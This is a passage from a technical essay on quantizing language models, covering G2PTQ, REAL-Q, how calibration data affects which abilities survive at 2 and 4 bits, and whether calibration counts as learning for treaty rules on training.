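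In the original two-weight example, the error after rounding the first weight was 0.16 − 0.72 × d₂ + d₂², which is smallest at d₂ = 0.36. If errors from earlier blocks add −0.2 × d₂, the minimum moves to 0.46, so the gradient correction is 0.10. With β at 0.5, the second weight moves by 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.41.

Liu and colleagues tested the slower version of G2PTQ, which refreshes its estimates four times per block, on Qwen3-0.6B at 3 bits. They added its features to GPTQ one at a time. The original model's perplexity is 11.28.

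| Version | KL divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 1.50 | 55.60 |
| + error measured at the block's output | 0.507 | 18.73 |
| + refreshed estimates | 0.451 | 17.27 |
| + gradient correction | 0.363 | 17.48 |
| + KL divergence for the last block | 0.333 | 16.12 |
| All of these, without the limit β | 25.3 | about 1.3 trillion |

About 85% of the total reduction in KL divergence came from measuring error at the block's output, before G2PTQ moved any weights along a gradient. The gradient correction reduced KL divergence further but slightly worsened perplexity. The correction also depends on refreshed estimates, because the gradient is zero at the original weights.

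G2PTQ improves on GPTQ most at 2 bits, where Llama 3 8B averaged 51.2% on seven question-answering tests with G2PTQ and 38.6% with GPTQ. The original model averaged 69.8%. At 4 bits, Llama 3 8B averaged 69.4% with G2PTQ and 68.4% with GPTQ. For the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 4 bits, the two methods differed by less than half a point.

REAL-Q, also from September 2026, puts ordinary gradient descent inside GPTQ's sweep. After rounding each group of 128 columns, it runs a batch of calibration text through the current block, makes a backward pass and updates all the unrounded columns with one Adam step. In a layer with 4,096 columns, the last group receives 31 of these steps before rounding. The loss measures changes in the block's outputs and weights them by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. REAL-Q estimates this effect beforehand with a backward pass through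 the whole model, and later backward passes cover at most two blocks.

In most of their 4-bit tests, Zhang and colleagues calibrated on about 4.2 million tokens. REAL-Q reduced the KL divergence of Qwen3-1.7B from 0.213 with GPTQ to 0.061, and raised average accuracy on ten tests from 52.2% to 54.6%. The gains on Qwen3-32B were much smaller, with KL divergence falling from 0.050 to 0.042 and accuracy rising from 71.4% to 71.7%. Zhang and colleagues calibrated on one part of WikiText2 and measured KL divergence on another, so the improvement might be smaller on other kinds of text.

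REAL-Q has much in common with QAT, including high-precision weights, an optimizer and repeated backward passes. But it rounds each weight once and does not change it afterward, and its loss does not reward predicting the calibration text better than the original model did.

### Tuning after quantization

At 2 bits, developers often follow quantization with a short period of fine-tuning to recover lost accuracy. Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 Bits*, freeze the stored integers and train only the numbers that convert them back into weights. For an ordinary grid, these are the scales and any offsets. Some 2-bit methods instead use a codebook, a table of short lists of weights. If each list holds eight weights, the file stores one 16-bit number for every eight weights in the model, and that number selects one of 65,536 lists. Fine-tuning adjusts the values in the lists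 but not which list each group of weights uses.

The loss combines the KL divergence from the original model's predictions with cross-entropy on the actual next tokens. Both require a backward pass through the whole model. On Phi-4-mini at 2 bits, tuning the codebook raised average question-answering accuracy from 61.8% to 63.8%, compared with 71.0% for the original. A QAT method that used about twice as much computation reached 53.0% with an ordinary grid. The codebook accounts for most of the difference between the two methods, since the model scored 61.8% before tuning. Sukthanker and colleagues also found that the best data for recovery depends on the data used for calibration.

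Tseng and colleagues tested another form of recovery tuning, which adjusts parameters that are still unquantized to make up for errors in layers already quantized. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 2 bits, tuning cut KL divergence from 0.356 to 0.185 for GPTQ and from 0.241 to 0.147 for YAQA, so GPTQ with tuning did better than YAQA without it.

DiscQuant is even closer to QAT. Like AdaRound, it lets each weight round only up or down, but it uses gradient descent on the whole model's KL divergence. Tseng and colleagues describe DiscQuant and similar methods as "essentially constrained QAT". Optimizing this objective directly didn't guarantee a better result. At 4 bits on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DiscQuant had a KL divergence of 0.061, compared with 0.038 for GPTQ and about 0.028 for YAQA.

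### Computing a gradient or following it

A treaty could ask whether a procedure runs a backward pass, or whether it uses gradient descent to change the model. These tests give different answers for several methods:

| Method | Backward pass through | What gradient steps change | Data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoRA | nothing | nothing | calibration sample | layer outputs |
| GuidedQuant | whole model | nothing | 4.2 million tokens | layer outputs, weighted by effect on the loss |
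| YAQA | whole model | nothing | 4 to 130 million tokens | original predictions |
| AdaRound | one layer | rounding choices | 1,024 images | layer outputs |
| BRECQ, AutoRound | one block | rounding choices | calibration sample | block outputs |
| OmniQuant | one block | scaling factors and clipping | calibration sample | block outputs |
| CafeQ | no part of the model | transformations | none | original weights |
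| SpinQuant | whole model | rotations | calibration sample | next tokens |
| AWP | nothing | weights | calibration sample | layer outputs |
| G2PTQ | one block | weights | calibration sample | block outputs, then predictions |
| REAL-Q | whole model once, then one or two blocks | weights | up to 4.2 million tokens | block outputs |
| Recovery tuning | whole model | scales or codebooks | fine-tuning text | original predictions and next tokens |

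A ban on backward passes would cover GuidedQuant and YAQA, which never take a gradient step, but not AWP, which takes ten. A ban on gradient descent would cover AWP but not GuidedQuant or YAQA, and it would also cover CafeQ, which uses no text. Whether this second ban covers G2PTQ would be open to dispute, since G2PTQ uses gradients to change the weights but moves them directly to an estimated minimum instead of taking small steps downhill.

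The backward-pass test also depends on how a programmer writes the code. For a single layer, software can compute the gradient with a backward pass or with a formula, as AWP does. A developer could rewrite AdaRound to use a formula and get the same quantized model.

A narrower rule could cover only gradient descent on the whole model's final loss. It would include SpinQuant, DiscQuant, recovery tuning and QAT, but exclude AdaRound and BRECQ. REAL-Q would be borderline because its loss only approximates the effect on the final predictions. The drafter would also have to define what counts as changing a weight. An 8-billion-parameter model with one scale for every 128 weights has about 63 million scales. Tuning them leaves every stored integer the same but can change nearly all of the 8 billion weights the model computes with.

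None of these rules would cover EoRA, even though it can add half a million parameters to a layer and fit all of them to the calibration text.

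## What does the calibration data leave behind in the model?

The rules in the previous section depended on how a method computes its changes, but a treaty rule could instead depend on what those changes do to the model. If calibrating on mathematics made a model better at mathematics than it was before, few people would accept that the developer had only compressed it. To find out what the calibration data contributes, researchers quantize one model several times with the same method and change only the data.

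### Early tests

Lin and colleagues ran such a test for AWQ in 2023. They calibrated OPT-6.7B at 3 bits on either biomedical abstracts or company emails and tested each version on both kinds of text. With both AWQ and GPTQ, the model did better on the kind of text used for calibration. When the calibration text didn't match the test text, perplexity was 0.5 to 0.6 higher with AWQ and 2.3 to 4.9 higher with GPTQ.

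Perplexity shows little about what a model can do. In 2024, Miles Williams and Nikolaos Aletras measured performance on tasks instead. Sukthanker and colleagues credit them with being the first to show that task scores depend on the calibration text, though their tests were only at 4 bits and mainly used web text. Until then, most developers had assumed that any generic sample would do. According to He and colleagues, work from this period found that changing the source of the text could affect results more than changing the compression method.

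### Subject matter at 4 bits

In 2025, He and colleagues tested whether calibration text on a subject protects a model's ability in that subject. They quantized the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, each time using 128 calibration sequences from Wikipedia or from a question-and-answer collection on common sense, mathematics or computer code. The table gives Llama 3's scores in percent, each averaged over several benchmarks and five runs.

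| Calibration text | AWQ: common sense | AWQ: math | AWQ: code | GPTQ: common sense | GPTQ: math | GPTQ: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.6 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 65.6 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Wikipedia | 65.3 | 36.5 | 38.7 | 65.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 69.4 | 34.2 | 36.2 | 68.8 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| Math questions | 64.2 | 41.9 | 35.9 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 32.2 |
| Code questions | 63.9 | 33.4 | 44.6 | 62.8 | 29.8 | 39.3 |

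Calibrating on each set of questions instead of Wikipedia text raised the score in that subject by about 4 to 6 points and lowered the scores in the other two by 1 to 3 points. Perplexity also rose. One would expect this trade-off from methods that minimize error on a sample. A 4-bit grid can't represent every weight exactly, so some error remains. The calibration text determines which inputs count most, and the method shifts the error toward the others.

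The language of the calibration data had an even larger effect. When He and colleagues calibrated Llama 3 with GPTQ on Japanese web pages, it scored 16.7% in math, about half its score when calibrated on English pages. Qwen2.5-7B was much less sensitive to language.

When He and colleagues increased AWQ's calibration sample for Llama 3 from 128 sequences to about 4,000, the quantized model's math score fell from 36.5% to 35.2%. In ordinary training, thirty times as much data would normally make a large difference. But AWQ only measures averages and picks from 20 settings per layer, so a small sample already provides almost all the information it can use.

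Some of these results need caution because the paper's figures don't always agree. In the text, Llama 3 scores 44.3% on code after calibration on C4, a large collection of web pages, and 34.8% after calibration on Wikipedia. The results table has the same 34.8% for GPTQ with Wikipedia text, but 35.8% for C4. Qwen2.5-7B's code score with GPTQ also drops from 57.7% with 16 samples to 34.0% with 128. Swings that large suggest that something besides the calibration text affects the code scores. AWQ also gained as much from matching text as GPTQ did, which is surprising because AWQ takes so little from its sample.

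### Calibration recipes at 2 bits

Quantizing to 2 bits does far more damage, so the choice of what to protect matters more. In October 2026, Sukthanker and colleagues published the most detailed study of this choice. They quantized three models to about 2 bits with YAQA, which uses backward passes to measure how rounding affects the model's predictions. The calibration text came from four public sources: educational web pages, worked solutions to math problems, programming exercises and general instructions.

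They took between 128 and 2,048 sequences from each source. They computed the matrices that describe each source once, then averaged them with different weights to test mixtures without running the text through the model again.

The question-answering score in the next table averages seven tests, most of them multiple choice. The generation score averages GSM8K (school math problems) and HumanEval (short programming problems), which both require the model to write out its answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token, while the other two models use all of theirs.

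| Calibration text | Questions: Phi-4-mini | Questions: Llama 3.1 8B | Questions: Qwen3-30B-A3B | Generation: Phi-4-mini | Generation: Llama 3.1 8B | Generation: Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.0 | 73.1 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 42.9 | 61.8 |
| Web | 63.3 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 54.0 |
| Mathematics | 58.5 | 62.1 | 64.5 | 37.4 | 26.6 | 61.8 |
| Code | 55.9 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 18.7 | 22.6 | 48.9 |
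| Instructions | 56.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 49.8 |
| Half web, half mathematics | 62.6 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 24.7 | 17.8 | 56.5 |
| Equal mix of all four | 58.8 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 59.3 |

Across all the recipes tested, question-answering scores varied by 7.4 points for Phi-4-mini, 4.9 for Llama and 3.9 for Qwen. Generation scores varied by 26.7, 17.0 and 13.5 points. A developer who tested only question answering would choose web text for Phi-4-mini, and the model would lose most of its ability to solve math problems. Calibrated on web text, it solved 17.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 54.1% when calibrated on mathematics text and 81.9% for the original model.

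The source of the calibration text mattered much more than the particular passages. Sukthanker and colleagues drew two new samples from each of the web and mathematics sources, quantized Phi-4-mini again with each sample, and then gave every version the same short tuning on web text. The three versions calibrated on web text scored between 18.0 and 19.2 on generation, compared with 45.4 to 47.2 for the three calibrated on mathematics.

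### Crossing web text with mathematics

That short tuning was part of a larger experiment by Sukthanker and colleagues. After calibration, they ran recovery tuning, which adjusts the codebook of a 2-bit model by gradient descent. They used either web or mathematics text for calibration and either one for recovery, which gives four combinations. They ran each combination with three random seeds, using 3.3 million tokens per recovery run. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including perplexity on held-out web and mathematics text.

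| Calibration | Recovery | Questions | Generation | Perplexity, web | Perplexity, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 73.1 | 42.9 | 6.86 | 2.70 |
| Web | none | 65.1 | 9.6 | 9.37 | 4.03 |
| Web | web | 66.0 | 11.0 | 8.58 | 3.79 |
| Web | mathematics | 66.1 | 14.1 | 8.88 | 3.53 |
| Mathematics | none | 62.1 | 26.6 | – | – |
| Mathematics | web | 64.0 | 30.3 | 11.22 | 3.08 |
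| Mathematics | mathematics | 62.5 | 28.4 | 13.82 | 3.13 |

Calibrating on mathematics instead of web text raised the generation score by 16.8 points (95% interval 13.9 to 19.2), averaged over the two kinds of recovery. The choice of recovery text changed the score by only 2 or 3 points, even though recovery is the stage that trains on the text by gradient descent.

The better recovery text, web or mathematics, was also whichever had not been used for calibration. Sukthanker and colleagues found the same pattern on Phi-4-mini, then correctly predicted it for Qwen3-8B, a model they had not used to develop the study. This may be because recovery helps most with the kind of text that calibration neglected. On Phi-4-mini, web recovery lowered web perplexity from 16.08 to 12.52 after mathematics calibration, but only from 12.18 to 10.62 after web calibration.

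The perplexities show the same trade-off as the 4-bit scores. Calibrating on mathematics kept Llama's perplexity closer to the original model's on mathematics text but pushed it further away on web text. No quantized version predicted either kind of text as well as the original did.

Programming scores are further evidence that calibration protects abilities the model already has. Without any recovery, switching the calibration data from web text to mathematics raised Llama's scores on two sets of programming problems, from 7.3% to 20.7% on HumanEval and from 12.4% to 30.8% on MBPP. The worked math solutions probably protected something that math and programming both require, such as the ability to keep a long chain of steps consistent, since they are unlikely to have taught the model to program.

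Copied test questions don't explain the gains. No GSM8K problem shares a run of 13 words with any of the sources. A few MATH-500 and HumanEval problems do, but leaving them out did not change the reversal on Phi-4-mini.

However, the length of the text could explain part of the effect. In the Phi-4-mini runs, the mathematics samples averaged 3,455 tokens and the web samples 934. Sukthanker and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the quality of the data from its quantity. Long samples of any kind might help a model keep its ability to write long answers, and the gains in programming would fit that explanation too.

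### Why some studies find little effect

Many comparisons at 4 bits find that the choice of calibration text hardly matters, and Sukthanker and colleagues say the same. In He and colleagues' results table, switching between Wikipedia, C4 and a third general collection changed AWQ's scores on Llama 3 by about 1 point. Three differences between the studies explain most of the disagreement.

The number of bits is the most important factor in how much the calibration text matters. At 4 bits, the best quantized version of each model in Sukthanker and colleagues' study lost at most 2.3 points on question answering, so better calibration text could recover little. But Phi-4-mini lost 7.4 points on generation even at 4 bits, so it is plausible that He and colleagues could find an effect on math and code at that precision.

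Perplexity and multiple-choice scores can hide damage that shows up clearly in generation. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rate the right answer above a few others, and small errors rarely change the order. A written solution can fail at any step. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each of 50 steps, it reaches the right answer 61% of the time. At 2% per step, that falls to 36%.

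The data also affects some quantization methods more than others. The next table shows how question answering changed when Sukthanker and colleagues switched the data from web text to mathematics for Llama 3.1 8B at 2 bits. VPTQ is a codebook method that uses only the layers' inputs, as GPTQ does. EfficientQAT trains the weights one block at a time, and BitDistiller trains the whole model.

| Method | Web | Mathematics | Loss |
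|---|---|---|---|
| YAQA | 65.1 | 62.1 | 3.0 |
| VPTQ | 63.3 | 57.8 | 5.5 |
| EfficientQAT, block training only | 58.1 | 48.0 | 10.1 |
| BitDistiller | 56.1 | 38.0 | 18.1 |

Models quantized with EfficientQAT and BitDistiller, the two methods that train the weights, lost the most general ability when the calibration text was narrow. Ordinary fine-tuning has a similar effect, since a model trained on one subject tends to get worse at others. But training may not explain all of the loss, because both methods also use ordinary grids, which work poorly at 2 bits.

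### Traces of the text itself

Models can memorize training text and repeat it, so a treaty inspector or a copyright holder might want to know whether the quantized weights also retain any of the calibration text.

GPTQ is unlikely to make the model memorize passages from the calibration text. The text affects each layer's weights only through the Hessian, and many different texts could produce the same Hessian and so the same quantized weights. GPTQ also uses the text only as input. It never compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, which is the step that lets ordinary training memorize a passage. This argument doesn't extend to newer methods that include that step, such as SpinQuant and the recovery tuning described above.

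If a quantization method fitted the model closely to its calibration text, the quantized model should at least do unusually well on similar text. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report relevant figures in *LoopQuant*, though they did not set out to test this. They quantized four language models that run the same layers several times in a row, using six methods and 128 calibration sequences from WikiText2. For every model, method and precision in their main results, perplexity rose by a larger percentage on WikiText2, the source of the calibration text, than on C4.

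The comparison is limited because WikiText2 may be more sensitive to rounding. A stage of the paper's own method that uses next-token loss gives better evidence. It lowered the perplexity of Nanbeige4.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, by 4.5% on WikiText2 and 5.8% on C4. Most of the gain from the calibration text evidently carried over to other text.

These results concern the style and source of the calibration text. The experiments in this section measure performance on other text, so they don't show whether someone could detect a particular calibration passage. A direct test would compare a quantized layer's error on the calibration passages with its error on other passages from the same source. If the error were consistently lower on the calibration passages, an outsider could use the difference to tell which passages the developer had used.

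Someone who has the original weights and suspects that a particular sample was used for calibration could also rerun the quantizer on that sample and see whether the same integers come out. A match would confirm the guess, but recovering unknown text from the weights would be far harder.

### Can a calibrated model beat its original?

In several published results, a quantized model appears to outperform the original by more than chance would explain. This should not happen if calibration only protects existing abilities.

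The oldest result comes from the original GPTQ paper. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, OPT-175B scored 75.59% before quantization and 76.80% at 4 bits. LAMBADA has about 5,150 passages, so the quantized model got roughly 60 more of them right. Yet its perplexity worsened on all three text collections that Frantar and colleagues used, including C4, which had supplied the calibration passages. A model that had learned from C4 should have predicted C4 better. Rounding changes many answers slightly, so some test scores will rise by luck.

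*All for 1-Bit* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) reports a much larger gain, but only in perplexity. When the chat version of Google's Gemma 3 12B was compressed to 2.5 bits per weight, its perplexity on WikiText2 fell from 25.20 to 15.88, but its average score on seven benchmarks also fell, from 72.20% to 70.44%. Training chat models to hold conversations can make them worse at predicting encyclopedia articles. Confident mistakes also raise perplexity sharply, so a compressed model that makes less confident predictions can score better without having gained any knowledge.

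A model's score can depend heavily on the format of the test. At 4 bits, Qwen3-30B-A3B's generation score rose from 61.8 to 66.2, but Sukthanker and colleagues decline to treat this as an improvement, and their HumanEval results support that caution. The original model solved only 33.5% of the problems when the prompt was a bare piece of code to complete, but 92.7% when the prompt followed the chat format it was trained on. A 2-bit version with recovery tuning scored higher than the original on the bare prompts (45.1%) but much lower in the chat format (76.8%). The 2-bit model had become worse at programming, and its gain on the bare prompts came from either better handling of an unfamiliar format or luck.

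The results of He and colleagues are the hardest to explain away. Llama 3 8B, quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, scored 1.6 to 3.7 points higher than the original in whichever subject the calibration questions covered. For Qwen2.5-7B, they calibrated with math questions chosen to activate the model in as many different ways as possible. The quantized model scored 57.3% in mathematics, compared with 48.3% for the original, which taken at face value means that calibration added 9 points.

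There are good reasons to doubt the comparison. After calibration on Wikipedia articles, Qwen2.5-7B also scored higher on code than its original, 62.1% against 50.9%. Wikipedia articles are poor material for learning programming, so the original's score may come from a different test setup. GPTQ uses the calibration text in rounding every weight, so it should have produced even larger gains if the models were learning from the text. Instead, both models scored below their originals in mathematics and code after GPTQ calibration on matching questions. He and colleagues argue that calibration preserves abilities rather than teaching them, and they compare calibration data to a diagnostic test and training data to a textbook.

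CafeQ, by Sun and colleagues, uses no calibration text. It bases its rounding on the weights alone, so any ability it preserves must come from the original weights. Its benchmark scores are comparable to those of GPTQ, which suggests that calibration text contributes little ability of its own. Average scores could still hide differences in particular subjects, where calibration text has its clearest effects.

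There is strong evidence, at least at 2 bits, that calibration data selects which existing abilities survive. The effect appears in several models and methods, holds up with fresh samples, and usually combines gains in one area with losses in another. The evidence that the data adds nothing is weaker because it is indirect. A 2-bit model that performs far worse than its original could still have learned something small from the calibration text. A better test would calibrate a model on invented facts, which can't have been in its original training data, and then ask about them. All the experiments described here used subjects that the models had already learned.

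## Is fitting weights to calibration data learning?

Calibration text can determine whether a 2-bit model still solves math problems, but there is little sign that it teaches a model anything new. Whether calibration is learning therefore depends on the definition, which might require any of five things: that the weights change, that the change depends on data, that the procedure minimizes an error, that it runs a backward pass, or that the model gains an ability it lacked.

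### Five possible marks of learning

| Mark | RTN | SmoothQuant | AWQ | GPTQ | QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights change | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The change depends on data | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The method minimizes an error measured on data | no | only in choosing α | yes | yes | yes |
| The method makes a backward pass | no | no | no | no | yes |
| The model gains an ability it lacked | no | no sign of it | no clear sign | no clear sign | yes, if it trains on new labels |

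A change in the weights is both too broad and too narrow a test for learning. It includes RTN but excludes in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023), adding examples to the prompt raised OPT-13B's accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 58.8% to 87.0%.

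If learning means any dependence on data, RTN doesn't qualify, but methods that use data very slightly do. SmoothQuant, for example, records the largest activation in each channel and computes a scaling factor from it. Under the same definition, setting a microphone's volume by the loudest sound in the room would also be learning.

RTN also minimizes an error, because it rounds each weight to the nearest grid value. Error minimization therefore separates GPTQ from RTN only if the error must be computed from data. The two errors are also closely related. If a layer's inputs were equally strong and uncorrelated, the layer reconstruction error that GPTQ minimizes would be proportional to the squared change in the weights, which RTN minimizes.

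Of the five methods, only QAT uses a backward pass, which may be what engineers mean when they call PTQ "training-free". But some methods, described below, teach a model new tasks without a backward pass.

Gaining a new ability is closest to the everyday meaning of learning, but requiring it would exclude a lot of ordinary training. For example, the base model that Counathe and colleagues trained on mathematics could already do a little mathematics, and training made it better. A more usable test is whether the model improved, which requires a baseline.

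### Mitchell's definition and its baseline

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell wrote the best-known definition of machine learning, which describes learning as "improving with experience at some task" (Mitchell 1997). In the formal version, which Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* reproduces, a program learns from experience E if E makes it better at task T, according to performance measure P. In Mitchell's example, T is playing checkers, P is the share of games the program wins in a world tournament, and E is practice against itself.

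For GPTQ, suppose the task T is predicting text, the performance measure P is perplexity on WikiText2, and the experience E is the 128 calibration passages. At 4 bits, OPT-175B has a perplexity of 10.54 with RTN and 8.37 with GPTQ. Compared with RTN, performance improves with experience, so GPTQ learns by Mitchell's definition. But the original model has a perplexity of 8.34, so compared with that, the GPTQ model is very slightly worse and has not learned.

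The checkers program doesn't have this problem, because there is only one version of it before practice. Quantization forces the weights onto a grid, which makes the model perform worse, and at the same time uses data to undo part of that loss.

Comparing with RTN comes closer to isolating the effect of the data, because both copies use the same grid. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Machine learning* favors this comparison, since its definition requires performance to improve as experience "increases", which makes the same method with less data the natural baseline. Birnick's result on damping implies that GPTQ with no data is RTN. By this wording, both GPTQ and AWQ learn, though AWQ soon stops, since He and colleagues found no benefit from thirty times as much calibration text.

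The case for comparing the quantized model with the original is that limits on training are usually meant to limit what AI models can do, and GPTQ makes a model cheaper to run without making it more capable.

The answer also depends on P, the performance measure. On LAMBADA, the 4-bit OPT-175B scored slightly higher than the original. However, Mitchell's definition doesn't count gains that are due to chance, because the experience has to cause the improvement.

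It is also unclear which program is supposed to be learning. GPTQ is a program whose task is to produce good 4-bit copies. It makes better ones with calibration text than without, but it keeps nothing from one job to the next.

Older definitions don't settle the matter either. University of Minnesota Duluth's *Intro to Machine Learning* lists several:

- Herbert Simon (1983) required a change that lets a system do the same task more effectively the next time. This points to the original model as the baseline, so GPTQ fails.
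- Marvin Minsky (1985) called learning "making useful changes in our minds". If a model's weights count as a mind, even RTN passes, because a smaller model is useful.
- John McCarthy (1968) described learning as building or modifying representations of what one experiences. GPTQ does build such a representation, the Hessian, but discards it once the layer is on the grid.

### The case against: the target is the old model

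The best argument that GPTQ does not learn concerns its target. GPTQ tries to reproduce the outputs that the layer already gives. If there were no grid, it would minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖² over all possible matrices Ŵ. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

(Ŵ − W)XXᵀ = 0

Ŵ = W

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of XXᵀ gives the second line, which no longer contains the calibration data. The best weights are therefore the ones the model already had, whether the text comes from Wikipedia, Japanese web pages or a random-word generator. If XXᵀ has no inverse, damping makes it invertible, and the second line still holds.

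Now suppose the developer wants the layer to produce some new outputs, Y. The same steps give

(ŴX − Y)Xᵀ = 0

Ŵ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

This is ordinary linear regression. The solution now depends on the new outputs, Y, instead of the old weights, W. Setting Y to the old outputs, WX, gives back W.

The row with two weights of 0.4 outputs 0.78 and 0 on its two calibration tokens. The best weights for reproducing those outputs are still 0.4 and 0.4. If the developer sets the targets to 0.78 and 0.672 instead, the best weights become 1.9 and −1.1, and the row's output on the second token changes from 0 to 0.672.

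The error is like a bowl with the best weights at the bottom. In ordinary training, the data determines where the bottom is, but in GPTQ the bottom is always at the original weights. There the data determines only how steeply the sides rise in each direction, which is how much error a change to the weights adds. The grid keeps GPTQ from reaching the bottom, so it looks for a nearby grid point where the error is still low.

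The influence of the calibration text should therefore fade as the grid gets finer. Each extra bit roughly halves the grid spacing, which cuts the bound on GPTQ's error to a quarter. With enough bits, GPTQ returns to the original weights whatever the calibration text, whereas QAT on new labels produces different ones. In the mathematics experiment by Counathe and colleagues, 4-bit QAT scored 45.1%, close to the 46.1% from the same training in 16 bits and far from the starting model's 24.2%.

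The argument also covers AWQ and SmoothQuant. Without rounding, their scaling factors cancel out, so the model's outputs stay the same whatever the text.

It needs a qualification for successors of GPTQ that use the target Birnick recommends, the original layer's output on the original inputs. If X̂ stands for the inputs after earlier layers have been quantized, the objective is ‖WX − ŴX̂‖², and the best weights without a grid are

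Ŵ = WXX̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹

These weights generally differ from W and depend on the text. Suppose a layer has one weight of 0.4, and quantization has changed its inputs on two tokens from 1 and 2 to 0.8 and 2.2. The best weight is 0.38 for both tokens together and 0.5 for the first token alone. The data now affects the best weights, but only because they compensate for errors that quantization introduced earlier. If those errors shrink to zero, X̂ becomes X and the best weights are again W.

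### The case for: regression on a grid

In practice, GPTQ always uses a grid, which the derivation above leaves out. The original weights are not available on a 4-bit grid, and the best available weights depend on the calibration text. GPTQ therefore solves a constrained least-squares problem on data. Statisticians often constrain regressions, for example by requiring every coefficient to be positive, and still call the result a fit.

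GPTQ also matches textbook accounts of how learning algorithms work. In *Twelve Key Ideas In Machine Learning*, Domingos breaks learning into representation, evaluation and optimization, with squared error among his examples of evaluation and greedy search among his examples of optimization. GPTQ represents a layer as weights on a grid, evaluates it by squared error and optimizes it greedily, one column at a time. The textbook chapter *Learning Issues* reduces learning to a search for the model that best fits the data, given a bias toward some models over others. But Domingos describes a learner's input as examples with their correct outputs, while GPTQ gets its outputs from the layer it is compressing.

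Another sign of learning is that GPTQ can overfit. Lin and colleagues warn that it may do so and distort features the model had learned. Zhao and colleagues got better results at 2 bits by penalizing large weight changes, which also suggests overfitting. Converting a file to a smaller format can't overfit, because it uses no sample. GPTQ uses its sample to estimate how each layer's inputs vary together, and if the sample is unrepresentative, GPTQ puts its rounding errors in the wrong places. It is fair to say that GPTQ learns about the inputs, even if the model learns nothing from them.

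The rounding choices in a single layer could in principle encode the whole calibration sample four times. A layer with 16.8 million weights offers one choice per weight between rounding up and rounding down, which amounts to 2.1 MB of information. The 262,000 tokens of calibration text take about 0.5 MB at two bytes each. These figures don't support the reply a defender of GPTQ might make, that choosing between two neighboring grid values is too small a change to teach a model anything.

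Experiments on random networks show that a network can learn a great deal from selecting which weights to keep. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou et al., 2019) filled image-recognition networks with random weights, froze them, and used gradient descent to learn a mask, which decides whether each weight stays as it is or becomes zero. Before masking, the networks were no more accurate than guessing, at about 10% on handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives accuracy in percent on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In the rescaled version, all the remaining weights in a layer are multiplied by one number, which is much like the scale of a quantization grid.

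| Network | Random weights, learned mask | Same, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Zhou and colleagues sum up their view as "masking is training". Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) went further in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*. They gave every weight a score, kept only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and updated the scores with the straight-through estimator, which QAT also uses. They never changed the value of a weight, yet inside a large random network, Wide ResNet-50, they found a smaller one that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

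A mask gives each weight two options, and so does rounding up or down. A procedure that only picks among fixed options can therefore still be learning. But both teams used labeled images, which gave their networks something new to learn, so their results don't show that GPTQ learns when its target is the model's own output.

GPTQ's rounding procedure works equally well with a new target, using the same code with different starting weights. In the example above, regression on the new outputs gave weights of 1.9 and −1.1. Given those weights and the same Hessian, GPTQ would store 2 and −1, and the row would output 0.975 and 0.672, close to the 0.78 and 0.672 the developer asked for.

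### Learning without a backward pass

Since GPTQ makes no backward pass, one might conclude that it can't be training. But Malladi and colleagues fine-tune language models with forward passes alone. Each step of their method, MeZO, works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction, which is a list of small changes to all the weights.
2. Move the weights a little way in that direction and measure the loss on a batch of examples.
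3. Move them equally far the other way from the starting point and measure the loss again.
4. Divide the difference between the two losses by the distance between the two points, which gives the slope.
5. Return to the starting point and move the weights downhill along the same direction.

If a model has a single weight w and its loss is (w + 1)², the loss is 16.0801 at w = 3.01 and 15.9201 at w = 2.99. Dividing the difference of 0.16 by the 0.02 change in w gives a slope of 8 at w = 3, the same as a backward pass. With billions of weights, the slope along one random direction gives very little information about the full gradient, so MeZO needs many more steps. Malladi and colleagues ran it for 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning.

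The table shows results for OPT-13B on three of eleven tests, each with 1,000 training examples. The model classifies film reviews in SST-2, answers questions about a passage in SQuAD, and judges whether a statement follows from a text in CB.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | MeZO | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| SQuAD | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| CB | 46.4 | 67.9 | 83.9 |

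On seven of the eleven tests, MeZO or one of its variants came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it, using about a twelfth of the memory. MeZO works only on a pretrained model, and only when a prompt describes the task. It also does worse with few examples. *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports an average of 64.8% for MeZO on six language tasks with a small training set, compared with 73.0% for training with a backward pass. Despite these limits, OPT-13B clearly learned to classify film reviews.

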